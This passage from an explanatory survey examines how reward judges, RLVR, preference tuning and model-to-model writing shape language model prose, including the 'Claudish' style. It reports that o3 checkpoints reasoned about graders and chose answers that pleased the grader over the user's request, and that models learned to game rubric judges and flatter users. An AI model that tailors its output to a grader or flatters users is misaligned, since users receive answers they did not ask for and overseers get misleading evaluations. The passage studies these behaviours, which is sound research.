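| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, most of the new credits late in training were false. Scores also fell on HealthBench, a separate medical test, where the model trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training.

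The mistakes fell into three groups. In 36% of cases the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 35% it credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point. If the basil rubric asked for advice to let the soil dry out between waterings, a careless judge might accept "adjust watering", which is on the right topic but leaves out whether to water more or less. Training with such a judge would reward vague wording that touches on every topic.

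Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. It measures gaming by the growing gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. Hiding criteria may discourage a model from catering to particular ones, but it wouldn't solve the basil problem. If half of the eight criteria are hidden at random, the focused answer still averages 0.25 and the exhaustive one still scores 1. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubric before training, which could help more if the repair adds weight for relevance.

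### Judges that prefer models to experts

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) removed a section from well-written academic papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write a replacement of about the same length. When the same two models were then asked which version was better, they preferred the model's section to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they judged with rubrics that GPT-5.6 generated, the model's section won every time.

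The generated rubrics were mostly checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. They favoured what Li and colleagues call a "mini-paper", a section that squeezes in material from the whole paper. Human authors leave much of this material out of an introduction because it appears later, but the checklists deducted points for each omission. In early tests without a length target, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their scores. Setting a target corrected the length, but models then spent much of their reasoning trace counting words.

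Li and colleagues repaired the rubrics by having another model, Kimi K2.6, repeatedly revise the instructions for generating them so that human-written sections would score higher than those by Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model. On papers not used in the revision, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for Muse Spark's. The new rubrics rewarded selecting relevant material and keeping to the section's purpose.

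Because the researchers built these rubrics to favour human writing, the scores are not independent evidence that the human sections were better. Li and colleagues found that the human lead over GPT-5.6 was larger for well-written papers than for poorly written ones (1.39 points against 0.37). This is some evidence that the scores reflect writing quality, but it depends on ratings by another model, Muse Spark, of how well written the papers were.

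They then used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-27B on the new rubrics. After each round of training they generated new rubrics aimed at the model's remaining weaknesses. They trained on the first two sets and kept the third for testing. The scores are scaled so that human writing gets 10:

| Rubric set | Before training | After training on set 1 | After training on sets 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 8.1 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
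| Set 2 | 10.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Set 3 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

After the first round, the model beat the human sections on the set it had trained on, got much worse on set 2 and made no progress on set 3. It had clearly learned a rubric without becoming a better writer in general. The second round seems to have brought a broader improvement. In a small blind test on their own papers, the researchers preferred the final model's sections to the original model's by 16 to 2. They are experts on those papers, but they also invented the method, so a test with other readers would be more convincing.

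The quality of the judge still matters with better rubrics. Even with the repaired rubrics, the small Qwen3.5-27B judge rated Muse Spark's stories and Wikipedia sections above the human originals, while the stronger judges did not.

### Surface style that the rubric missed

The repaired rubrics left some features of style unprotected. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to continue public-domain novels for about 300 words. They compared surface features of its prose with those of the novelists' own continuations. In one version, they added a score computed by code.

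| Measure | Human | Before training | Rubric reward only | Rubric and code rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length, in words | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Standard deviation of sentence length | 12.58 | 6.44 | 14.83 | 12.23 |
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
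| Different words as a share of all words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training with the rubric alone nearly tripled the score, but it also doubled the average sentence length and produced fewer, longer paragraphs. The original model's sentences were too short and had too few semicolons, and training overcorrected both. The judge may have treated long sentences and semicolons as signs of literary quality, but the experiment can't distinguish this from drift in features the judge didn't detect. Li and colleagues say only that model judges seem much less reliable than code at assessing such measurable features.

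The code computes twelve features of each passage. For each one, it measures how far the passage is from the human continuation:

$$z_f = \frac{|x_f - h_f|}{\sigma_f}$$

Here $x_f$ is the model's value, $h_f$ is the human value for the same passage and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation across human passages. A feature scores 1 if $z_f$ is at most 1, and above that the score falls linearly to a minimum at $z_f = 4$. The rubric reward is multiplied by the average of the twelve scores.

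Suppose human sentences in a passage average 17 words and $\sigma_f$ is 5. A continuation whose sentences average 27 words has $z_f = 2$. If the minimum score is 0, sentence length scores 2/3. With full marks on the other eleven features, the average score is 0.97, so the reward falls by about 3%. GRPO can magnify this small deduction when the continuations are otherwise equally good.

The code reward removed about 74% of the excess sentence length, 64% of the shortfall in paragraphs and 96% of the excess semicolons, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2. Sentence length may not have recovered fully because any value within one standard deviation gets full marks. Some features did not recover, and vocabulary became slightly less varied. The average of the twelve scores rose from 0.61 to 0.71, just above the original model's 0.68.

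This remedy also needs a human passage to compare with each output. Such passages are easy to find for novels, but few everyday questions come with an expert's answer. Text that matches the statistics of human prose can also still be hard to follow.

### Reasoning about the grader

Selection could have produced every change in prose described so far. Separate evidence indicates that some models do reason about their graders. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied checkpoints of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. In one hand-picked example, the user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model decided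 to satisfy the grader.

What a model writes in its trace doesn't always match what it does next, so Højmark and colleagues also tested the effect of its beliefs directly. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and users preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its supposed grader prefers, beliefs about the grader must be affecting the style.

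They did this for three features of code style: list comprehensions, double quotation marks and defensive coding (adding checks for unexpected inputs). Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preferences more than earlier ones did, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little over training. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

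These results are about code. For prose, Højmark and colleagues mention that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output to it. This is an observation from Anthropic, not a controlled comparison. No published experiment appears to show that a model's stated reasoning about its grader changed its prose.

Researchers could test this with the same method, by giving one copy of a model documents claiming that graders prefer long, comprehensive answers and another copy documents claiming that they prefer short, selective ones. They could then compare the two copies' answers to ordinary questions and check whether any difference was larger when the trace mentioned a grader.

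## Which stage of training changes the style

If a model's answers become clipped after an update, the cause could be RLVR, imitation of another model, preference training or a judge that favours dense text. The most direct way to find out is to compare two checkpoints that differ in only one stage of training, such as DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, which differ only by RLVR.

### What a fair comparison needs

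Comparing two checkpoints requires the same prompts and settings for both, including the sampling temperature, the length limit and any built-in instructions. This is easy to get wrong, and the instructions in Clark and colleagues' Olmo comparison did not match.

The trace and the final answer also need separate scores. If a model writes a 10,000-token trace and a 400-token answer, the trace makes up 96% of the text. The sentences in the answer could double in length and the average sentence length of the whole text would hardly change.

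Even within the answer, a change in length can look like a change in style if we count the answers that contain a feature such as a semicolon. A writer who averages one semicolon every 200 words would use at least one in about 39% of their 100-word answers and about 95% of their 600-word answers.

*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared eight pretrained models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, and measured how much the grammar of each response overlapped with that of the text it answered. The tuned model had more overlap in all eight pairs. But the tuned models also overlapped more with unrelated texts, because their responses contained more grammatical structure that could match. When the researchers held the amount of structure constant, the result reversed.

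A difference between two checkpoints could also be an accident of a single training run, because results can depend heavily on the random seed, as they did in Clark and colleagues' small experiment.

Two commercial releases rarely meet these conditions, because they usually differ in several stages of training and outsiders can't hold any stage constant. Graphite's comparison of Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is therefore only weak evidence about which stage changed the style.

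### The stages of Olmo 3

Open models make a better comparison possible. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. The institute released the training data and the checkpoints from each stage along with the finished models. Olmo 3 Think writes a reasoning trace before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. These are the stages for Think:

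| Stage | Training material |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including web pages and academic PDFs |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and general knowledge, including some instructions and reasoning traces |
| Long-context training | 50 or 100 billion tokens, to prepare the model for long documents |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.3 million examples, with many of the traces written by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek R1 |
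| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of responses, one from Qwen3-32B (preferred) and one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B (rejected) |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts covering mathematics, code, checkable instructions and chat |

Think therefore differs from the base model in imitation and preference training as well as in reinforcement learning. The imitation stage makes the effect of RLVR especially hard to isolate, because R1 had already been trained with RLVR and Think could pick up the resulting habits before receiving any RLVR itself. Ettinger and colleagues removed examples with excessive repetition or too many Chinese characters, so some of the strangest habits probably weren't passed on to Think. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes the recipes for both Think and Instruct as distilled from various leading open and closed models.

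In the preference stage, the larger model's response in each of Think's pairs counted as the better one. Nobody compared the responses, so this isn't RLHF in the usual sense. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model, so it can reinforce anything that distinguishes the larger model's writing, including its style. Ettinger and colleagues found that larger models write longer responses and that DPO often makes the trained model's responses longer too. For Instruct, they kept only chat pairs whose two responses differed by at most 100 tokens in length.

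DPO and imitation can also have opposite effects when they use the same preferred responses. One 7B development model had an average benchmark score of 70.3. Further training to imitate Qwen3-32B's responses lowered the score to 64.5, while DPO on pairs in which those responses were preferred instead raised it to 72.9. These scores don't measure style, but they suggest that knowing whose text a model trained on isn't enough to predict what it learned.

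Even the last stage combines verifiable rewards with scores from a judge model. About 20% of its prompts are general chat, and Qwen3-32B scores each answer to these from 0 to 1. Comparing the DPO checkpoint with the finished model would therefore measure the combined effect of both kinds of reward. The stage also has no KL penalty to keep the model close to its earlier style.

### Which Olmo checkpoints isolate RLVR

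The cleanest comparison is between Olmo 3 Base 7B and one of the RL-Zero models, which Ettinger and colleagues trained from that base model with reinforcement learning alone. The RL-Zero models have separate versions for mathematics, code, precise instructions and a general mix. The mathematics and code versions are best for studying a correctness reward.

| Pair | What differs | Main difficulty |
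|---|---|---|
| Base 7B and RL-Zero Math or Code | RLVR | A base model is poor at chat, so the prompts must suit both |
| Think after DPO and finished Think | Reinforcement learning | A judge scored about a fifth of the prompts |
| Think 32B versions 3.0 and 3.1 | 1,550 more steps of the same run | The judge is still part of the reward |
| Instruct and Think | Imitation, preference and reinforcement learning data | Almost any stage could explain a difference |

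In the first pair, the base model's midtraining data already included reasoning traces and instructions, so a style that becomes common in RL-Zero may have come from midtraining. The comparison would still be valid, but RLVR would have made the style more common rather than introduced it.

Clark and colleagues' density scores for the Olmo family come from base, Instruct and Think models, so they have the problem described in the table's last row. Applying the same measures to Base and RL-Zero Math would be much more informative, and essay assignments would be suitable prompts for both models.

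Ettinger and colleagues' AlpacaEval results give a hint about final answers. In this chat test, a model judge compares answers with those of another model and adjusts for length. The researchers removed the reasoning traces first, so the scores reflect only the text addressed to the user.

| AlpacaEval score | After imitation | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
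| Think 32B, version 3.0 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Think 32B, version 3.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| Instruct 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Instruct 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval score every time. Reinforcement learning then lowered it for every model except Think 7B, and the longer run of Think 32B erased all the gain from DPO. Repeated evaluations of one model vary by about 1.2 points, so the larger falls are unlikely to be noise. Over that longer run, Think 32B's score on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar writing constraints, rose from 34.4 to 68.1.

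The judge may have scored the answers lower for their content rather than their style, and model judges have biases. Even so, another experiment by Ettinger and colleagues gives a reason to suspect the checkable rewards. When they trained a 7B model only on instructions that a program could check, its AlpacaEval score tended to fall as it got better at following them. Mixing in the other prompts kept the score high, which they credit to the judge's reward. The 32B runs also used the judge's reward, but there it evidently wasn't enough to keep the score from falling.

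People also influenced the style, because Ettinger and colleagues chose some checkpoints partly by "vibe tests", informal checks of how the model answered. For Instruct, they ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and another that did better in the vibe test. Comparing stages therefore requires knowing which candidate the finished model came from.

### A study of 17 models and 24 features

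Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 features of style, such as bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". The main comparison covers 13 existing models, and the other four are small models that Mahapatra trained to test a remedy. The abstract gives enormous figures, up to 209,675%. For each feature $f$, the percentage is

$$\text{AR}(f) = \frac{P_M(f)}{P_C(f)} \times 100$$

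where $P_M$ is how often the feature occurs in the model's output and $P_C$ is how often it occurs in a large collection of human text. A score of 100% means that the two rates match.

The largest figure is for headers written by OLMo-1B-Instruct, a small model from an earlier Olmo generation. It is large mainly because $P_C$ is tiny. Mahapatra used Dolma as the baseline for Olmo models and the Pile for most others, and the two collections differ a great deal.

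| Feature, as a percentage of tokens | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Headers | 0.034 | 0.000042 |
| Bullet points | 0.112 | 0.0089 |
| Semicolons | 0.876 | 0.140 |
| Parentheses | 2.39 | 0.484 |
| "Delve into" | 0.00006 | 0.00042 |

Multiplying the ratio by Dolma's rate gives the model's header rate, about 0.088%, or one header every 1,100 tokens. Against the Pile, the same output would have a ratio of about 260%. If the Dolma sample was about as large as the Pile one, at 30 million tokens, it contained only around 13 headers. For "delve into", the ratio is higher against the Pile than against Dolma. A model that used the phrase exactly as often as Dolma does would have a ratio of 100% against Dolma and 700% against the Pile.

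Headers average 16,853% of the human rate across all 13 models, and about 785% without OLMo-1B-Instruct. The lower figure is still well above the human rate, but the abstract's figure mostly reflects one model compared with human text that has almost no headers.

The genres don't match either. All the model text came from 15 prompts for explanatory essays, such as an analysis of remote work. The human collections contain all kinds of documents, and the Pile includes program code, which may explain why it has so many semicolons. Mahapatra acknowledges that the setting matters, and argues that people mostly ask models for formal explanations, a genre in which headers and lists are common. This is plausible, but some of the measured difference is still between essays and other kinds of documents. Human essays written from the same 15 prompts would be a better baseline.

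To test the effect of training, Mahapatra compared four base models with their instruction-tuned counterparts. These are the averages over all features:

| Pair | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 808% | 10,460% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 397% | 1,087% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,239% | 1,064% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 294% | 698% | 0.46 |

The data are too weak to support Mahapatra's conclusion that instruction tuning and RLHF don't cause the distinctive style. The average more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and a large p-value only means that the test didn't detect a reliable difference. The ratios vary so much that the test could easily miss a real one. The data also don't show that instruction tuning is responsible, because the increase for OLMo depends heavily on headers. The Mistral pair compares a version 0.3 base model with a version 0.2 instruction-tuned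 model, so the second model wasn't trained from the first.

None of the pairs isolates the effect of RLVR, but they mainly show that some familiar habits exist before any of this training. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B has the highest score for "delve into", 17,759%, though that is still only about one use in every 9,400 tokens.

### How many token choices RLVR changes

A more precise approach is to give two checkpoints the same unfinished text and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team did this for Qwen2.5-32B before and after RLVR. The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the probabilities at every position in the trained model's solutions to AIME problems.

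For example, if only two words are possible at some position and training raises the probability of one from 50% to 90%, the divergence is about 0.10 with natural logarithms, which is the team's threshold for a large change. Raising it from 50% to 60% gives only 0.005.

With SimpleRL, a training recipe that keeps the model fairly close to its starting point, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has a looser cap on updates and no KL penalty, it was close to zero at more than 83%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions, spread throughout the response. This makes supervised fine-tuning a more likely cause than RLVR of a style that shows up in nearly every sentence, at least when the training examples differ a lot from what the model would have written.

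RLVR made few changes, but they had a large effect on accuracy. The team let one model write a solution and replaced its choice with the other model's wherever the two disagreed strongly. The table shows how many replacements it took to roughly match the other model's accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Writing model | Tokens replaced | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
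| Base, with SimpleRL's choices | 38 | 3.9% | 8% | Above 25% |
| SimpleRL, with the base model's choices | 29 | 5% | 26% | Below 8.3% |
| Base, with DAPO's choices | 280 | 7.8% | 8% | Above 44% |
| DAPO, with the base model's choices | 173 | 10.1% | 45% | Below 8.5% |

Many of the replacements would look interchangeable to a human reader, yet they led to different solutions. So RLVR can favour one wording over another even when both seem to mean the same thing, which could allow odd wording to spread.

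RLVR mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly. Where the two models disagreed strongly, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. In the same way, RLVR could promote a style that the base model uses only occasionally.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also recovered the accuracy of trained models by replacing a small number of tokens. It explains the small number by showing that updates concentrate on tokens the model considers unlikely. The reason is in the gradient. For a sampled token with probability $p$, the push on the token's own score before the scores become probabilities is proportional to

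$$A\,(1-p)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. If $p$ is 0.99, as for a digit that the model is copying, the factor is 0.01. If $p$ is 0.2, it is 0.8. Optional words such as "that" often have middling probabilities, so the same advantage can push them much harder than it can push a predictable digit.

The share of positions that RLVR changes, 2% in these figures, doesn't measure how much it changes a model's style. Most positions in a mathematical solution are predictable, and most of the unchanged ones are numerals and operators. Everyday prose has more places where several words would do, so the share of changed positions could be higher there. Even at 2%, 20 tokens would change in a 1,000-token answer, which could be enough to remove every optional "that".

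The method can also miss changes in style. Both models predict the next token from the text that the trained model has already written. If that text begins with "Primes <20:", the base model will probably predict more notes too, so their predictions will agree from then on, even though the base model would have started with a full sentence. The team did find that the average differences were largest near the beginning of responses, with a smaller rise at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. A slight but widespread preference, like the shift from 50% to 60%, would also barely show at any one position, though counting words over many answers would easily detect it.

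A control with random rewards, like the one in *Mirage or Method?*, would help show which changes in style depend on correctness. Ettinger and colleagues point out that when a base model has already seen the test questions, spurious rewards can work as well as true ones, so higher scores don't prove that the model learned from the correctness signal. Likewise, if a stylistic habit spreads just as much under random rewards, its link with correct answers can't be the reason.

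### Styles that become rarer

If RLVR promotes some wordings, others must become less common. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, studied this with persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a particular character, such as a carpenter or a child in kindergarten. They model RLVR as a filter on styles. If training reaches the best possible balance between the reward and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the probability of style $s$ on problem $x$ becomes

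$$\pi^*(s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\left[1 + (e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s,x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the style's original probability and $\mu(s,x)$ is how often the original model solves the problem when it writes in that style. With a weak KL penalty, the new probability is roughly proportional to the original probability times the success rate.

Suppose a model writes plainly 80% of the time and playfully 20% of the time, and is right in 90% of its plain attempts and 45% of its playful ones. Multiplying each style's share by its accuracy gives 0.72 and 0.09, so playful answers fall from 20% to about 11% of the total. According to this formula, a style becomes much rarer if it does badly but disappears only if it almost never leads to a right answer. The formula relies on the KL penalty, which many developers leave out. Without one, Clark and colleagues' small model sometimes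 stopped using one of two equally correct wordings entirely.

GRPO can only reward attempts that the model makes, so it is hard for a rare style to recover, even if it would have worked. A style that the model uses 1% of the time will appear in about 8% of groups of eight attempts, and one that it uses 0.1% of the time will appear in fewer than 1% of them.

Oh and colleagues applied several kinds of training to the same starting model, with matched training budgets. Their role-play measure comes from PersonaGym, a test of how consistently a model stays in character. The accuracy figures are averages over different personas.

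| Training | Role-play score | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 42.5% |
| Imitation of reference solutions | 2.53 | 34.6% |
| Imitation of solutions rewritten in character | 3.31 | 37.4% |
| RLVR | 3.06 | 46.8% |
| RLVR with persona prompts | 3.41 | 47.1% |

Ordinary RLVR lowered the role-play score by 0.13, while imitating the reference solutions lowered it by 0.66. The drop from RLVR is small enough that the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the result. Oh and colleagues also report that a model judge found Llama 3.1 8B more like a kindergartener than Qwen3-32B in 50.2% of comparisons, and Qwen more like one in 33.0%. Only the Qwen model had been through RLVR, but the two models differ in almost every other way, so RLVR may not be the cause.

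In the last row, the model was still rewarded only for correctness, with the usual KL penalty, but each training prompt included a randomly chosen persona. Its role-play score rose above that of the untrained model, probably because the prompts made it try many styles during training, so correct answers in those styles could also earn a reward.

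## Whether current models write for other models rather than people

Outsiders can't compare a commercial model's training stages the way they can Olmo's, so they depend partly on what the developers tell them. On 23 September 2026, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude said he thinks its prose became strange because it learned to write for other models. IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026) gives his name as 杰克逊·克尼恩, apparently Jackson Kernion, and mostly paraphrases him in Chinese, so the translations below may not match his exact English wording.

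### The reader a text fits

Here, the intended audience of a text means the readers whose knowledge and memory it fits, whether or not the writer had them in mind. A tax form may suit accountants better than first-time filers, even if its designers wanted the opposite. This definition is useful for language models because researchers can test who understands a text much more easily than they can find out whether a model intended anything.

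Suppose a coding agent (a model that edits and runs code by itself) has spent an afternoon repairing a program that sends reminder emails. Here is a summary for another agent that has the whole session in its context:

> Went with option 2, and the Tuesday case now passes. Kept the lock, since dropping it brought back the race. Backfill is gated on a decision about the 41.

Here is a summary for a colleague returning from two weeks' leave:

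> Some customers were getting the same reminder email twice. The program that sends reminders now records each email before sending it, and skips any email it has already recorded. A test that repeats what happened to one of these customers now passes. I also kept the rule that only one copy of the program can run at a time, because the duplicates came back when I removed it. The records still mark 41 old reminders as unsent, although they went out. Do you want me to correct those records?

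"Lock", "race" and "backfill" are ordinary programming terms, so the colleague may well know them. "Option 2", "the Tuesday case" and "the 41" are labels from the session, and knowing how to program doesn't help with those. The agent can look back and find what each label refers to.

The short summary would also suit a person who had sat through the whole session. Text written this way fits a reader, whether model or person, who has just done the same work. It is hard to follow for someone who wasn't there, or who was there but has forgotten what option 2 was.

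### What users call Claudish

Users call the style Claudish. In the University of Waterloo's 2026 *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng says it describes fairly complicated relationships in very concise statements, relying on compact technical expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". Deng, who built a translator for Claudish, says the style is surprisingly hard to understand for people who haven't spent much time with coding agents.

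Deng noticed that many of the words already existed in technical fields he didn't know well. Claude can use precise terms from many fields at once, and few people know them all. Text that does this suits a reader with a model's range of knowledge, even if it contains no labels from an earlier session.

Clark and colleagues quote an example from a coding session with Claude Opus 5: "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original." Programmers call a failing test red, so this probably means the new tests all failed on the old code, as they should if they can detect the bugs. Opus 5 used this wording four times in one conversation.

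Some Claudish isn't compressed at all. Xataka's *Ha nacido el "Claudés"* contrasts a plain sentence, which says some data is correct but in a hard-to-read format, with the kind of thing Claude Fable 5 tends to write instead. The second version announces that the honest form is asymmetric, makes the same point about the data, and then repeats it as a slogan. In Spanish, it has 21 words and the plain sentence has 11. A good memory might help a reader with compressed text, but it wouldn't make the announcement or the slogan more useful.

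"Load-bearing" is a similar case, because it is no shorter than "essential". *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that one user counted 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 in Opus 4.7. Jadhav thinks one person's count is not enough to establish the exact figures, but that the complaints about the word are consistent enough to put the jump beyond doubt. The complaints are weaker evidence than he suggests, since people notice a word much more once everyone is joking about it.

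### The Anthropic engineer's account

According to Kernion, Opus 4.6 was the last Claude model to write really well. He says Anthropic then put more emphasis on mathematics and code, and later models also got a lot of practice writing technical explanations for other models. He considers this practice the main cause of Claudish, which he compares to the way of speaking that develops in a group whose members talk only to one another.

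He adds that models have far more working memory than people and notice subtler cues, so an explanation that suits a model can be much too dense for a person. Some training rewards favoured explanations that models could understand, and others favoured ones that people could. The more mathematics and code a model trains on, the more its developers have to reward concise explanations that people can follow.

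An explanation doesn't necessarily become dense because a model reads it. As an illustration, a reward could be 1 if a reader answers a question correctly after reading a summary and 0 otherwise, minus 0.001 per word. IT之家 doesn't describe Anthropic's actual rewards. The table applies this example to the two email summaries, using invented success rates. The model reader has the session in its context.

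| Summary | Words | Model reader is right | Average reward from model | Colleague is right | Average reward from colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29 | 95% | 0.921 | 50% | 0.471 |
| Full | 96 | 95% | 0.854 | 90% | 0.804 |

With the model as the reader, the short summary gets the higher reward only because of the per-word penalty. Without that penalty, both summaries would average 0.95. So a model reader removes a reason to spell things out, but something else has to make the text shorter, such as a length penalty or a limit on the writer's output. IT之家 mentions neither. Kernion's remedy, a reward for concise explanations, could make the problem worse if it only counts words.

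### Evidence for the premises

There is some indirect evidence that training on mathematics and code has increased. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a review of that model, quotes Anthropic's announcement, which begins with improvements in advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. But better training methods may have improved coding without a larger share of training going to it. Anthropic also promises better slides and documents, so it evidently didn't present the new model as a worse writer.

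Customers quoted in the announcement praise the model's token efficiency. This suggests that using fewer tokens matters commercially, though it doesn't show that Anthropic used a length penalty. According to the review, Opus 4.7 goes on at unnecessary length. Both can be true, since a model can save tokens while it works and still write a long final answer, or write one that is both long and dense.

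Kernion is the only source for the claim that Claude practised explaining things to other models. He should know what the training contained, but he could know that without knowing which part of it caused the style. To find out, Anthropic would have to train a model without this practice and compare its style with Claude's. Outsiders could try something similar on a small open model, as Clark and colleagues did with a length penalty.

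He is also the only source for his description of the rewards. Li and colleagues' model judges preferred sections written by models, which makes his description plausible, but they may have preferred those sections for their coverage rather than for being easy to understand.

Besides the difference in memory, there is other evidence that models can cope with denser text than people can. Clark and colleagues cite studies that used language models to predict human reading times. The method assumes that people slow down at words they find hard to predict, so a model that processes text as people do should give those words a low probability. Larger models often predict reading times less well than smaller ones, and limiting a model's memory makes it match human behaviour better.

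Predicting reading times is different from understanding a dense summary, though, and not every model benefits from reading shorter text. When Roytburg and colleagues gave small models the beginnings of reasoning traces, longer traces were generally more useful. A small model that sees part of a trace needs more spelled out than a frontier model that has the whole session in its context. Writing for models could therefore lead to quite different styles, depending on which model was the reader in training.

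The timing is also uncertain. Clark and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.6 or 4.7, so the only measurement here from either side of the supposed decline is the count of "load-bearing", a single expression. In *Why I'm falling out of love with Claude*, a writer who had used Opus 4.5 on a book complains mainly about Opus 4.7 but suspects that the problems began with 4.6, which Kernion describes as the good model. Running Clark and colleagues' prompts on Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 would show whether and when density rose.

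### Leakage from reasoning traces

The researcher Peter Henderson has suggested that the style spreads from reasoning traces into answers. This could happen in two ways. Training could reinforce clipped notes in the trace, and the habit could carry over to everything else the same network writes. Or the model could pick up wording from the trace it has just written. If the user turns reasoning off, the style should fade in the second case but remain in the first.

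The Olmo results fit leakage fairly well, because Think, which writes a trace, used less plain wording than Instruct. However, the two models also trained on different data.

Other results give less support to the idea that the style of reasoning traces carries over into answers. In Jose's study, models wrote coherent answers even after illegible traces, and the Claude models' traces were legible. OpenAI's o3 used some of the strangest vocabulary in its traces, yet Claude's answers were the ones that got a nickname. This is good evidence that nonsense doesn't carry over much, but the style of terse, readable notes still might.

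### Communication between agents

Agents increasingly write for one another, as when one divides a job among several others or leaves notes for a later session. If training rewards the success of the whole job, it will reinforce wording that the next agent can use, even if nobody ever set explanation as a task. This differs from Kernion's account only in how models come to write this way, so outside observers would find it hard to tell which account is right.

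Xataka reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is plainer and more direct than Claude Code. It also reports, citing the newsletter User Mag, that Deng sees Codex slowly drifting towards Claude Code's style, perhaps as part of a new English optimised for agents. The explanation predicts this convergence if all the companies train their agents in similar ways, but so far the drift is only one observer's impression.

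### House style and the taste of raters

Claude's voice may also be partly a choice. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, cmart (2026) argues that the voice must be at least semi-deliberate because GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 4 write more normally. That doesn't quite follow, because companies' training data and rewards differ in many ways that nobody chose for their effect on style.

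cmart also considers whether the voice came from raters picking one sentence over another millions of times, and doubts it. Authors have competed for readers for centuries without ending up with Claude's style. The comparison isn't quite fair, because raters look at two answers side by side for a short time. A punchy phrase can win that comparison and still annoy someone who meets it fifty times a week.

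Raters' preferences have shaped models' verbal habits before. Jadhav describes a user who, in July 2025, answered "Yes please" when Claude Code asked whether to delete some code. It replied, "You're absolutely right!", although the user had made no claim. Jadhav connects this to 2023 research from Anthropic, which found that raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with them and that models trained on those choices learned to agree. This explains the flattering phrase convincingly, but it explains missing words and stacked nouns less well, since raters tend to prefer longer answers.

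The style of Anthropic's own publications doesn't settle the matter either. cmart finds them easy to read, almost conversational, and nothing like Claude. So the people who write for the company probably don't admire Claude's style, but they may not be the people who decide how Claude writes. One of cmart's guesses is that some people at Anthropic want Claude's text to be easy to recognise, but he labels this as speculative and offers no evidence for it.

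Opus 5.5 shows how quickly a developer can change a model's surface habits. Franzen reports that it used em dashes 99% less often, while 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns still appeared at least twice as often in its articles as in human ones. Em dashes are no harder for people to read than for models, so writing for a different reader wouldn't by itself explain this drop. It seems more likely that the developer deliberately corrected one well-known habit.

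### Constant exposure

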